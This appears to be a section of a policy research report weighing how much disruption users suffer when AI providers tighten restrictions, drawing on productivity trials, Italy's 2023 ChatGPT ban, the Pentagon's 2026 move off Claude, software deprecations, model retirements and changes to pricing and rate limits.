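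On the tasks that developers did submit, the original participants were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the data.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Based on interviews and surveys, it attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of AI, but the trial had no group paid the old rate for comparison. The refusals are also a poor measure of how much work the developers would have lost, because METR's earlier trial had shown that developers' own estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable. For a provider considering a restriction, though, the expected loss may matter as much as the actual one, because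 customers who think they will lose a great deal will complain or leave even if they are wrong.

### A school trial with two versions of a chatbot

Skill is easier to measure in a classroom. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial conducted in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on their own, and they then sat a closed-book exam whose questions closely matched the practice problems. Practice and exam scores both counted towards the students' grades, and independent graders marked the work.

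The researchers assigned whole classrooms to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice; no student had AI in the exam. Control classes practiced with their textbooks and notes. GPT Base classes also had a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor classes had the same model, instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. For each problem, teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with a correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

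The table gives the results from the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Practice | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control (average score) | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base, compared with control | +0.137 (48% higher) | −0.054 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor, compared with control | +0.361 (127% higher) | −0.004 (no significant difference) |

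Students who had used the unrestricted chatbot did worse without it than students who had never had it. This supports the idea that withdrawing access can leave people worse off than never granting it. Based on the standard error, the loss could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. For students who had used GPT Tutor, the data are compatible with anything from a 9% loss to a 7% gain.

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that GPT Base might have misled students, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it outright. If so, students should have done worst on exam questions that matched the problems it most often got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for logical errors, which made up most of its mistakes, and only weak evidence for arithmetic errors. They favour the second explanation, that students used the chatbot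 as a crutch. The most common message students sent to GPT Base was a request for the answer.

Students with GPT Base did not notice the damage to their learning or exam performance, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam when they had not. If adults are no better at judging this, users asked how much they depend on a model will understate what they would lose without it.

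This is the most relevant experiment for choosing between a permissive and a strict launch, because it compares a looser and a tighter version of one model from the start. Students who lost the tighter version showed no measurable harm. They also did better during practice than students with the looser version, so the safeguard did not bring the usual loss of usefulness. But GPT Tutor, the tighter version, had the teachers' solutions as well as the restriction, and the trial did not test them separately. The restriction also worked by making students do more of the thinking, whereas a classifier that blocks questions about viruses would not make a biologist more self-reliant, except perhaps on the questions it blocks.

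The exam came straight after practice, so the trial didn't measure how long the disadvantage lasted. The students had also missed a chance to learn a new skill, which is different from a programmer with twenty years' experience forgetting an old one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar harm to unaided work and a greater tendency to give up.

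### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers in neighbouring countries before and after it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban within weeks. They tracked about 8,200 people in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian users' releases, which are finished versions of software published for others to download, fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Only about 2.4% of users made a release on a given day, and the ban lowered this share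 by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which does not report the 50% fall. It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before and after the ban. It found no significant effect on overall output. The one clear loss was in closing issues, the bug reports and requests attached to a project, which fell by about a third from a low base. Less experienced users became more productive: they were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

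ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and beginners were probably worse at spotting them. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction. Kreitmeir and Raschky can't distinguish between these explanations, and they measured experience only by the age of a person's GitHub account.

*Beyond Code* (2025), by a different team, estimates that the ban immediately lowered Italian users' productivity by 8.7%. Whether the estimated effect is positive or negative therefore depends on which people researchers include and what they count as output, but none of the later estimates is close to 50%.

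Italian programmers could limit their losses by using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, or two new chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard, all of which stayed available. Many people also looked for a way round the block. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week. Many employers prohibit such tools on work devices, so evasion was probably easier at home.

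Evasion also makes the ban's average effect smaller than its effect on people who obeyed it. If a third of the affected users in *Beyond Code* had kept their access through a VPN and lost nothing, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 13% for everyone else. A provider can't count on VPNs to soften the loss for its users, because a VPN gets people past a national block but not past a safety classifier, which screens requests wherever they come from. Users would have to trick the classifier or take the request to another company, and in both cases the safeguard would have failed.

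ChatGPT was only four months old at the time of the ban, so few programmers could have reorganised their work around it, and the study covers only four working days. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a government blocked a coding agent that a company had used for two years.

### The Pentagon's order to stop using Claude

In 2026 a much larger organisation, the Pentagon, had to give up a model it was already using. Anthropic had won a $200 million US defence contract in July 2025, and its Claude models were the first approved for classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Anthropic later refused to provide a version without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies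 to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

Fortune (2026) described Claude as already widely embedded in military and national security platforms, although the contract was less than eight months old. Installing a different model would take minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who relied on Claude was expected to take much longer. Air Force Times reported that recertifying systems could take months. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products that US forces were using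 in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Many users did not want to switch. Air Force Times found that some delayed, while others prepared to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. One contractor said that career IT staff hated the order because they had only just got military operators comfortable with AI. The contractor also complained that xAI's Grok often answered the same query inconsistently. Delaying and preparing to go back are what people would do if they thought a restriction might not last. Users who are waiting for a reversal do not adapt, so expecting one can itself make a restriction more disruptive.

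The Pentagon continued with the move, and by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department was close to finishing the move for its classified work. An October finish would come about seven months after the order, slightly over the limit. In March, users had warned that the move could take 18 months. Many of these users, who would have to do the work, opposed the move, which is a reason to discount forecasts of disruption from people who hope to prevent a change.

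On 27 August Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the wider campaign against Anthropic, including the order that military contractors cut unrelated business ties. The ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

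Accounts of the phase-out come mostly from officials and unnamed contractors, and none measures how much worse anyone's work became. The Pentagon could also order its staff to comply and had several large companies competing to replace Claude. A hospital or a ten-person startup, without those advantages, might have found the same change much harder. The Pentagon left because Anthropic would not loosen its existing terms, so the case is evidence about how hard it is to switch providers, but it doesn't show how a provider fares when it adds a restriction.

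### Losing part of a tool

Italy's ban and the Pentagon's order each took away a whole product, and the valuation surveys asked about losing every AI tool at once. A safety restriction usually removes a small share of what a model does, but the losses shouldn't be scaled down in proportion, because AI can help much more with some tasks than with others. METR's developer, for example, faced two hours of work with AI or twenty without. Suppose a classifier blocks 5% of what an average user does with AI. A proportional share of the $124.50 monthly valuation is about $6, but the loss will be several times larger if the blocked 5% includes work like that developer's.

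A partial restriction can also cause less disruption than the share of requests it blocks would suggest. Someone who meets an occasional refusal can take that question to another model and keep using the first for the rest, without retraining staff or recertifying systems, which seem to have been the slow parts of the Pentagon's move. This workaround is less effective when the model runs inside an automated process, because one blocked step can stop the whole job.

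Some evidence suggests that a restriction becomes harder to impose the longer a provider waits. In a small survey of 502 people in December 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median valuation of $0.52 a month, less than a twentieth of the figure fifteen months later. METR found it harder to recruit developers for work without AI in late 2025 than early that year. But models improved a great deal over the same period, so people may have valued them more because they were better, not because of habit. Delaying a restriction raises K in either case, but only habit would make existing users lose more than newcomers who never had access.

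No study here randomly assigned people to lose some of a model's abilities after getting used to them. The Turkish trial could have done this by adding a fourth group of classes that started the term with GPT Base and switched to GPT Tutor halfway through. Comparing those students with classes that had GPT Tutor all along would have given a direct estimate of the effect of tightening restrictions later instead of having them from the start.

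## Software histories: deprecations and security defaults

Software companies were removing features long before language models existed. They usually announced a date in advance, so anyone can check whether the removal happened on time, who got an exception and whether the company gave up. These cases can't replace the missing experiment on people who lose part of an AI model, but they show what happens when users have depended on a feature for years, which the studies of Italy's ban on ChatGPT could not.

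### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will rely on each of its observable behaviors, whether or not it is documented. Google's handbook on software engineering calls this Hyrum's law and illustrates it with a hash set, a common way for a program to store a collection of items. Suppose a programmer stores apple, banana, carrot, durian and eggplant. The language's maintainers don't guarantee the order of the items, but one version of the language might always return durian first, then carrot, then apple. The programmer writes a test that expects that order, and it passes for years. Then the maintainers make the hash set faster, which changes the order, and the test fails.

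In *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, the software engineer eaftan describes this problem during Java upgrades at a large company, where thousands of pieces of code might rely on a hash order that the documentation said could change. If each team had only been asked to fix its code, it could have made the same mistake again, so eaftan's colleagues made the order random. This did not end the problem completely. Google's handbook mentions code that uses the random order as a crude random-number generator, which would break if anyone made the order predictable again.

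Programmers can come to rely on how software currently behaves even when warned that it may change. According to Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, Google's engineers wrote in a comment that they might change how a tool called GoodFastHash worked, but other programmers built production systems that depended on its existing results. This held back later improvements.

A language model has far more observable behaviour than a hash set, and its provider promises very little of it. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, Tursio, had to move its database search tool off GPT-4-32k, an old OpenAI model. Tursio's prompts did not say that a question about change "over time" called for results in order. The old model had passed all the company's tests without that instruction, but GPT-4.1, which follows instructions more literally, left the ordering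 out.

Tone is also observable behaviour. The demands that Wu catalogued in the #keep4o posts include objections to unnecessary warnings, crisis-style replies and other changes that made GPT-4o less warm.

Users can also come to depend on a model's willingness to answer. A security firm might send suspicious code to a model every night because the model has never declined to analyse it. If the provider adds a classifier that blocks questions about malware, the nightly job fails, even though no contract guaranteed that it would work. Hyrum's law applies to loosening as well. A school could come to rely on a chatbot's refusal to write essays, so removing a restriction may cause slightly more disruption than it does in the two-period model.

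### Four attempts to take something away

Macros are small programs inside Office documents that businesses use to automate spreadsheets and criminals use to install malware. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Previously, users could run them with one click. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* gives malware and ransomware as the reason. Administrators could still exempt files and locations they trusted.

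Microsoft started rolling out the default macro block in April and reversed it in early July. Its notice, which AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft dont give up on this please* reprints, attributed the reversal to feedback. Neowin's *Microsoft strangely backtracks on decision to block Office macros by default* reported that some customers had complained about the hurdles to enabling macros they trusted. But AskWoody, a site read by people who manage Windows computers, urged Microsoft to keep the block because these administrators still needed help against ransomware. Olson's theory predicts that the people a restriction protects will stay quiet, but these administrators had reason to speak up because they knew they would have to clean up after an attack.

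Microsoft then said the reversal was temporary, and on 20 July it announced that the rollout would resume (Malwarebytes, 2022). The block had hardly changed. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had failed to announce the reversal properly and had responded to complaints by improving its instructions for users and administrators.

The security firm Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that the use of macros in attack campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly gives the firm's counts for VBA macros, the main modern kind, as just under 70 campaigns in the first month and just over 21 in the last. Because the period ends before the July reversal, these figures mostly reflect Microsoft's announcements and the early rollout. They don't show that attacks fell by two thirds, since attackers moved to archives, disk images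 and shortcut files. *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage dwindles*, by Wixey at the security firm Sophos, describes the same change.

SHA-1 was a method for reducing any file to a short fingerprint. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, signed the fingerprint of each certificate they issued. If an attacker could create two certificates with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless one would also make the forged one look genuine. In 2005 cryptographers showed that finding such a match would take about 2⁶⁹ steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the expected 2⁸⁰.

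In November 2013 Microsoft told certificate authorities to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by January 2016, and said Windows would stop accepting them in January 2017. Google and Mozilla made similar plans for their browsers, and the industry's standards body adopted the 2016 date. When Symantec, a large certificate authority, proposed issuing them for another year, researchers estimated that finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash would cost only $75,000 to $120,000. Symantec withdrew the proposal.

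Some companies that were slow to switch still got exceptions. In early 2016 Mozilla let Symantec issue a few more SHA-1 certificates for Worldpay, a payments company with about 10,000 terminals that could not handle the replacement. Companies could also keep using SHA-1 on their internal networks for a while. Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting public SHA-1 certificates in early 2017, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May, a few months late.

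The developers of the programming language Python released version 3 in 2008. It was deliberately incompatible with version 2, which they announced they would stop supporting in 2015. Many users did not switch, partly because the libraries they relied on had not switched either, and in 2014 the developers postponed the date to 2020. They also restored some old features to Python 3 to make conversion easier, and the maintainers of major scientific libraries pledged to drop Python 2 by the new date. In surveys by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, the share of Python developers who mainly used version 2 fell from 25% in 2017 to 10% in 2019. Support ended in January 2020, although companies such as Red Hat continued to maintain Python 2 for their own customers.

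Third-party cookies let an advertiser recognise the same browser on different websites. In January 2020 Google said it intended to remove them from Chrome within two years, once it had replacements that met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers. It postponed the removal to 2023, then 2024, then 2025. Britain's competition authority was worried that the change would strengthen Google's own advertising business, and Google had promised not to go ahead until the authority was satisfied. In July 2024 Google dropped the plan and proposed asking users to choose instead. It dropped that proposal in April 2025 and retired most of the replacement technologies six months later.

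| Withdrawal | Announced | Planned end | Actual end | Exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros from the internet | February 2022 | From April 2022 | From July 2022, after a reversal | Files and locations an organisation trusts | Block restored |
| SHA-1 website certificates | November 2013 | January 2017 | January to May 2017 | A few payment companies, internal networks | Completed almost on time |
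| Python 2 support | 2008 | 2015 | January 2020 | Support from other companies | Completed five years late |
| Third-party cookies in Chrome | January 2020 | 2022 | None | Temporary exemptions during a 2024 trial | Abandoned |

### How providers announce removals

These were all prominent changes with years of public discussion or a large security team behind them. Ordinary removals get much less preparation. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) examined 1,368 web APIs, the kind of interface businesses now use to reach language models, and found 251 new versions with removals or other changes that could break customers' software. For 87.3% of these, the previous version contained no deprecation notice.

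That figure comes mainly from a few large companies. Only 133 APIs had a breaking change that the researchers could study, and 102 belonged to Microsoft's Azure. Providers also tended to skip the notice for smaller changes. The median unannounced change affected five operations, compared with ten for a change that followed some notice. On the other hand, Yasmin and colleagues counted any deprecation notice in the previous version, even one about a different feature, so they probably overestimated how often providers gave proper warning.

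When providers did mark a feature as deprecated, they often left out information customers needed to prepare. Of 219 APIs with deprecated features, 99 suggested a replacement for every affected operation and 73 suggested none. Only five ever gave a removal date or version. Three sent a warning when a customer's program used the deprecated feature, so most developers would have had to reread the documentation to learn about the deprecation.

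Wu cites Brito and colleagues (2018) on the value of replacement messages, which help developers switch while the old feature still works. Such messages are more common in software that developers install themselves. Yasmin and colleagues quote typical rates of 66.7% for Java and 77.8% for C#. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026) found replacements for 231 of 300 sampled Android features, or 77%.

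Reversals are also common in this less visible work, even without public campaigns. Zhou and Walker (2017) studied 26 open-source Java frameworks and libraries and found that developers often cancelled deprecations and sometimes restored features they had removed.

Deprecation also requires deciding who should do the migration. Kao and colleagues (2022), whose work Wu summarises, look for strategies that balance what an API's developers invest against what its users gain by migrating. Google's handbook recommends giving the job to the team that wants the old system gone. That team can learn the conversion once and repeat it for everyone else, whereas users given only a deadline tend to resent it. This is easier inside one company, where the team can see and edit everyone's code. An AI provider can't rewrite its customers' software, though it could supply conversion tools or test their prompts.

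### When a language model changes or disappears

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and compared their dates with the official shutdown dates. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimated that 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%). In the uncorrected data, the median change came 39 days after the shutdown.

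Kim's data suggest that some of these applications had not already started to fail, although he describes them as if they had. Two people who read a sample of the late changes classified 40% as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Some applications may have been idle, and some developers may have stopped using the model earlier and updated the code later. If the sample is representative, about a third of all migrations were repairs after the shutdown. Kim's search also missed developers who abandoned their project or never named the old model in their notes.

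Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. In Kim's regression, the odds of a late migration are proportional to the notice period raised to the power −1.36, so doubling the notice multiplies the odds by about 0.39. If 80% of developers would otherwise be late, doubling the notice would lower the odds from 4:1 to about 1.6:1, so about 61% would be late.

But individual retirements vary a lot around that trend. OpenAI gave about six months' notice for several models, and between 59% and 97% of migrations were late. It gave a full year's notice for its Assistants API, and about 14% were late. Developers had to rewrite code to move off the Assistants API, whereas replacing a model can be as simple as changing its name, so they may have started early because they knew the work would take longer. The data include only one firm one-year retirement, so Kim can't tell whether the longer notice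 or the harder migration explains the lower rate.

In about 8% of genuine migrations, the failure was hard to notice because the program had caught the error and carried on with an apology, an empty result or invented content. One dog-identification app told every user that their pet was a golden retriever. A safety classifier that sends blocked requests to a weaker model could cause similar failures, because the program would receive a normal-looking answer and might never report a fault.

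Most repairs were small. Developers whose applications only sent prompts typically added six lines of code, while those who had trained a customised version of a model added almost 700. Of the developers who named a new model, 8% moved to a different provider. This fits the theory that switching costs protect a provider from losing customers, and it suggests that users bear most of K when a model retires. However, the provider usually had a successor ready. A developer whose product depends on a newly prohibited use would have more reason to leave, because the same provider's newer models would probably block that use too.

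Switching an application to a newer model by changing the model's name doesn't guarantee that it will work as before. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested upgrades between three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but performance became reliably worse on 8.3% of the items and reliably better on 11.3%.

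After the next upgrade, the average score on the same test fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might hardly notice the change, but a program that relies on an exact format could stop working, much like the test that relied on durian coming first.

Tursio's experience illustrates how much work this can involve. Its old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Rewriting them raised the GPT-4.1 pass rate to 100%. The company also had to migrate twice in quick succession, because after it moved to GPT-4.5-preview, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire the model. Rewriting the prompts worked because GPT-4.1 could still do the job when given clearer instructions. It would not help a customer whose request the provider had decided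 to block, unless the new prompts bypassed the safeguard.

### Why some withdrawals succeeded

A working replacement mattered in most of these cases. Website owners could replace a SHA-1 certificate with a newer kind, and most visitors wouldn't notice. Python 3 was a poor replacement at first because many libraries didn't support it, but migration became easier as they added support. Google never produced a substitute for cookies that satisfied both advertisers and the competition authority. The macro block came with no replacement, but organisations could exempt macros that had legitimate uses, which served much the same purpose.

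It is harder to say how much a fixed date contributes. The SHA-1 deadlines barely moved, while Google kept postponing the end of cookies, and each delay gave advertisers more reason to wait. But the delays were also a result of slow progress, since Google postponed the removal partly because its replacements weren't ready. In Kim's data, developers migrated from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model at a nearly constant rate, with no rush before the deadline. Google had listed an earliest possible shutdown date for the model and later moved the shutdown from March to June 2026. After several of Anthropic's shutdowns, which had firm dates and about 60 days' notice, weekly repairs jumped to 25 times their previous level. Even so, the firm dates didn't get most developers to move early, or even promptly afterwards, as the median migration away from an Anthropic model came 72 days after the shutdown.

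Google's handbook concludes from the company's internal projects that a deadline for leaving an old system needs enforcement, because users otherwise put the work off and warnings alone rarely get them to move. The handbook also says that enforcement can fail when the last remaining user runs something the whole company depends on. Worldpay was in a similar position in 2016, since refusing its request could have stopped shops from taking card payments.

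Coordination helped with SHA-1. If only one browser had rejected the old certificates, it would have seemed broken to its users, who could have opened the same sites in a rival browser. That risk was much smaller once the main browser makers had similar deadlines. The Python libraries' joint pledge had a similar effect, because a developer who stayed on version 2 would gradually stop getting updates to those libraries.

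The cookie case fits this explanation less well. Apple's Safari had blocked third-party cookies by default since March 2020, and Firefox blocked known trackers even earlier, so Chrome would not have been alone. But Google also sold advertising, and a regulator could object. Coordination may do little for a provider whose main worry is its own revenue or a legal dispute.

Evidence of danger can also help a provider keep to its decision. The low price of finding a SHA-1 collision undermined Symantec's case for delay, and administrators who had dealt with ransomware could explain why they wanted macros off. Python 2's developers had no comparable threat to point to, but they still ended support, five years later than planned. Four well-known cases are too few to rank these conditions, especially since successful removals usually met several of them at once.

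### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Old software can keep running on a user's own machine. Python 2 programs did not stop working when support ended in January 2020, and a company could accept the growing security risk and convert them later. Yasmin and colleagues point out that users of a web API can't keep an old copy, and the same is true of a hosted model. An AI provider therefore has more power to complete a withdrawal than Python's developers had, but its users lose the option to convert later, which made Python's slow transition bearable.

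A host can use that control to make the change less abrupt. Before Google's engineers remove an internal system, they often switch it off for short planned periods, then for longer ones, so that teams discover what depends on it while the engineers can still restore it. An AI provider could test a new classifier in the same way, and some customers would discover a dependency during an hour-long outage instead of a permanent one.

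The larger difference is that a deprecation is usually meant to move people to another way of doing the same thing. Nobody using SHA-1 needed its weakness, and Python 3 could do what Python 2 did. A safety restriction is meant to stop certain uses altogether, so a replacement that served everyone equally well would defeat it. The cookie plan, the one change that failed, was closer to a safety restriction because it aimed to limit a kind of tracking that advertisers wanted to continue.

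The macro block is probably the closest match to an AI safeguard, because it was meant to stop attackers while still letting legitimate businesses use macros. It also suggests that a safeguard can achieve only so much, since criminals switched to other file types, and people who want harmful help from a language model can likewise try another model.

Long notice is harder to justify when a model is already helping people do harm. A year's warning gives honest developers time to adapt, but it also gives the people doing harm another year to use the model. Microsoft could announce its macro block two months ahead because criminals had already been exploiting macros for years. A provider that has just discovered a new danger in its model may only be able to give customers a few days' notice.

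## Rate limits and prices tightened on existing users

Microsoft restored its macro block weeks after withdrawing it, but Google never removed third-party cookies. Companies that raise prices or cut usage limits vary just as much. Some back down within days, and others keep the change and wait for the protest to end.

### Companies that gave ground

Docker runs Docker Hub, where developers store and download container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run). Its Free Team plan gave organisations, mostly open-source projects, features such as private storage. On 14 March 2023 Docker told them they would lose those features in a month unless they paid, and that it might delete their data 30 days after that. Paid team plans started at $300 a year, according to TechTarget's *Docker Free Team concerns linger after mea culpa* (2023).

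Docker's *We apologize* (2023), published two days later, promised not to delete public images but kept the policy, which the company said affected under 2% of users. One engineer replied that trust in Docker was "completely gone" and asked whether another 30-day ultimatum would follow in a year. On 24 March Docker's chief executive cancelled the change. Johnston (2023) wrote in *We're No Longer Sunsetting the Free Team Plan* that both the policy and its wording had been wrong, and that Docker would refund anyone who had upgraded because of the change. In those ten days Docker had accepted more applications to its free programme for open-source projects than in the previous year. Many projects had apparently qualified for the programme all along, so Docker might have avoided much of the anger by enrolling them first.

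Unity makes an engine for building video games. Developers paid a subscription, or used a free version if they earned little, and owed nothing extra when people installed their games. On 12 September 2023 Unity (2023) announced a Runtime Fee of up to $0.20 for each new installation from 1 January 2024, for games above certain revenue and installation thresholds. The fee would apply to games already on sale, and their past installations would count towards the installation threshold.

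Unity told developers on its forum that over 90% of its customers would pay nothing, but the fee could be ruinous for free games that earn a few cents per player. Suppose a game on the Pro plan earned $2 million a year from 20 million installs, spread evenly over the year and all charged at the standard rate. Under Unity's sliding scale, the fee would have been about $73,000 a month, or $880,000 a year, which is 44% of revenue.

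One developer who had used the Unity engine for twelve years wrote that the fee might barely affect their own work, but that they no longer trusted Unity not to change its prices again. They also pointed out that five months earlier, Unity had removed a clause that let developers keep the terms of the version they were using. Some mobile studios turned off Unity's ads in their games.

Ten days after the announcement, Unity exempted existing games and everyone on the free plan (Whitten, 2023, *An open letter to our community*). It also let developers pay 2.5% of revenue if that was less than the fee, which would have cut the bill in the example to $50,000. In November, Unity put the promise about keeping old terms back into its contract. It cancelled the fee a year to the day after announcing it, and instead raised subscription prices by 8% for Pro and 25% for Enterprise (Bromberg, 2024, *A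 message to our community*). PC Gamer's *A year after outraging developers, blowing up its reputation* attributes the resignation of Unity's previous chief executive to the fee.

On 1 July 2023, Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, announced limits on how many posts people could read, without advance notice. TechInformed's *Elon Musk places reading limit to combat data scrapers* (2023) gives the first daily caps as 6,000 posts for verified accounts, 600 for unverified ones and 300 for new ones. Within hours Musk had raised them to 10,000, 1,000 and 500, according to DW's *Elon Musk applies temporary limits on reading Twitter posts* (2023). The Journal (2023) reported that "RIP Twitter" was trending by then. A few days later, Twitter said that the caps affected a small percentage of users and that advance notice would have helped bots evade detection. Musk had called the caps temporary, but Twitter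 apparently never announced when they ended.

Cursor, an AI coding tool, changed its $20 Pro plan on 16 June 2025, also without notice. Subscribers had received 500 fast responses a month followed by unlimited slower ones, according to FinTech Weekly's *Cursor's Pro Plan Rework Sparks Confusion, Frustration, and Refunds*. The new plan gave them $20 worth of usage at model developers' prices, plus unlimited use of Auto, a mode in which Cursor picked the model. Some subscribers thought "unlimited" covered every model and ran up unexpected charges.

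In *Clarifying Our Pricing* (4 July 2025), Cursor apologised and offered refunds but kept the new pricing. The old plan counted each request to Anthropic's Sonnet models as two, so it covered 250 Sonnet requests. The new plan covered about 225 median-length requests to Sonnet 4. Most subscribers therefore lost little, but the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones, so people who used Cursor for long tasks lost much more. That September, Cursor started charging for Auto as well.

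### Changes that held

Docker had already limited free downloads from Docker Hub in November 2020, after announcing the change in August. Downloads had previously been unlimited, but now anonymous users could make 100 every six hours and people with free accounts 200. Docker said that 1% of anonymous users accounted for roughly 30% of all downloads. It had also planned to delete free users' inactive images, but postponed this before it took effect. It's FOSS's *Docker dropping free team orgs* (2023) later called the episode a "fiasco", but the download limits stayed. A contributor quoted by Bernasocchi (2023), in *Docker is sunsetting Free Team organizations*, had seen curl and other projects move to GitHub's competing service, first because of the limits and later because Docker's open-source programme was too strict.

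In early February 2023 Twitter announced that free access to its API would end in a week. It postponed the date, then introduced paid plans in late March. The remaining free plan allowed little besides posting, and reading posts through the API cost at least $100 a month. Many bots and academic projects shut down. In May, after New York's transit authority had stopped posting service alerts on Twitter, the company restored free access only for public agencies that posted weather alerts, transport updates and emergency notices.

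Reddit's API had also been free, and independent developers used it to build apps for reading the site. Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would start charging, but developers learned the price only at the end of May, a month before it took effect. The price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests, so the popular app Apollo, which made 7 billion requests a month, would have owed about $20 million a year. More than 8,000 Reddit communities closed in protest on 12 June, most for two days. Reddit exempted moderation tools and non-commercial accessibility apps, and warned moderators who kept their communities closed that it could replace them. Reddit kept the prices, and Apollo shut down at the end of June.

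Subscribers to Anthropic's Claude plans already had a usage limit that reset every five hours. On 28 July 2025, the company gave a month's notice of two weekly caps, one covering all models and one covering only Opus 4. Anthropic expected the caps to affect under 5% of subscribers, and said that one person on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models (quoted in Willison, 2025). It estimated that the caps would allow 40 to 80 hours of Sonnet 4 use a week (The Decoder, *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*, 2025).

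Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025) reported that many developers had already been losing access for weeks, after only a few requests and with no explanation. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reported complaints that Anthropic was punishing many users for the behaviour of a few. Anthropic dropped the separate Opus cap in November 2025, when it released a newer Opus model, but kept the general weekly limit.

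### OpenAI's usage limits in 2026

OpenAI loosened and tightened its limits several times in 2026. Cohen (2026) wrote in *Beyond rate limits* that OpenAI was already selling credits to people who reached their limit in Codex, its coding agent, because a hard stop frustrated users who were getting value from it. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* advertised double the normal usage on the $100 plan until 31 May, so subscribers knew when the extra usage would end.

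On 13 July OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour limit on Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, leaving only a weekly cap. Six weeks later it gave Plus subscribers one day's notice that the five-hour limit was coming back. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for both products, said the limit evened out demand for computing power and stopped casual users from accidentally using up a week's allowance (Mendes, *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*). He had mentioned the plan to restore the limit earlier and then postponed it. Subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans kept the looser terms.

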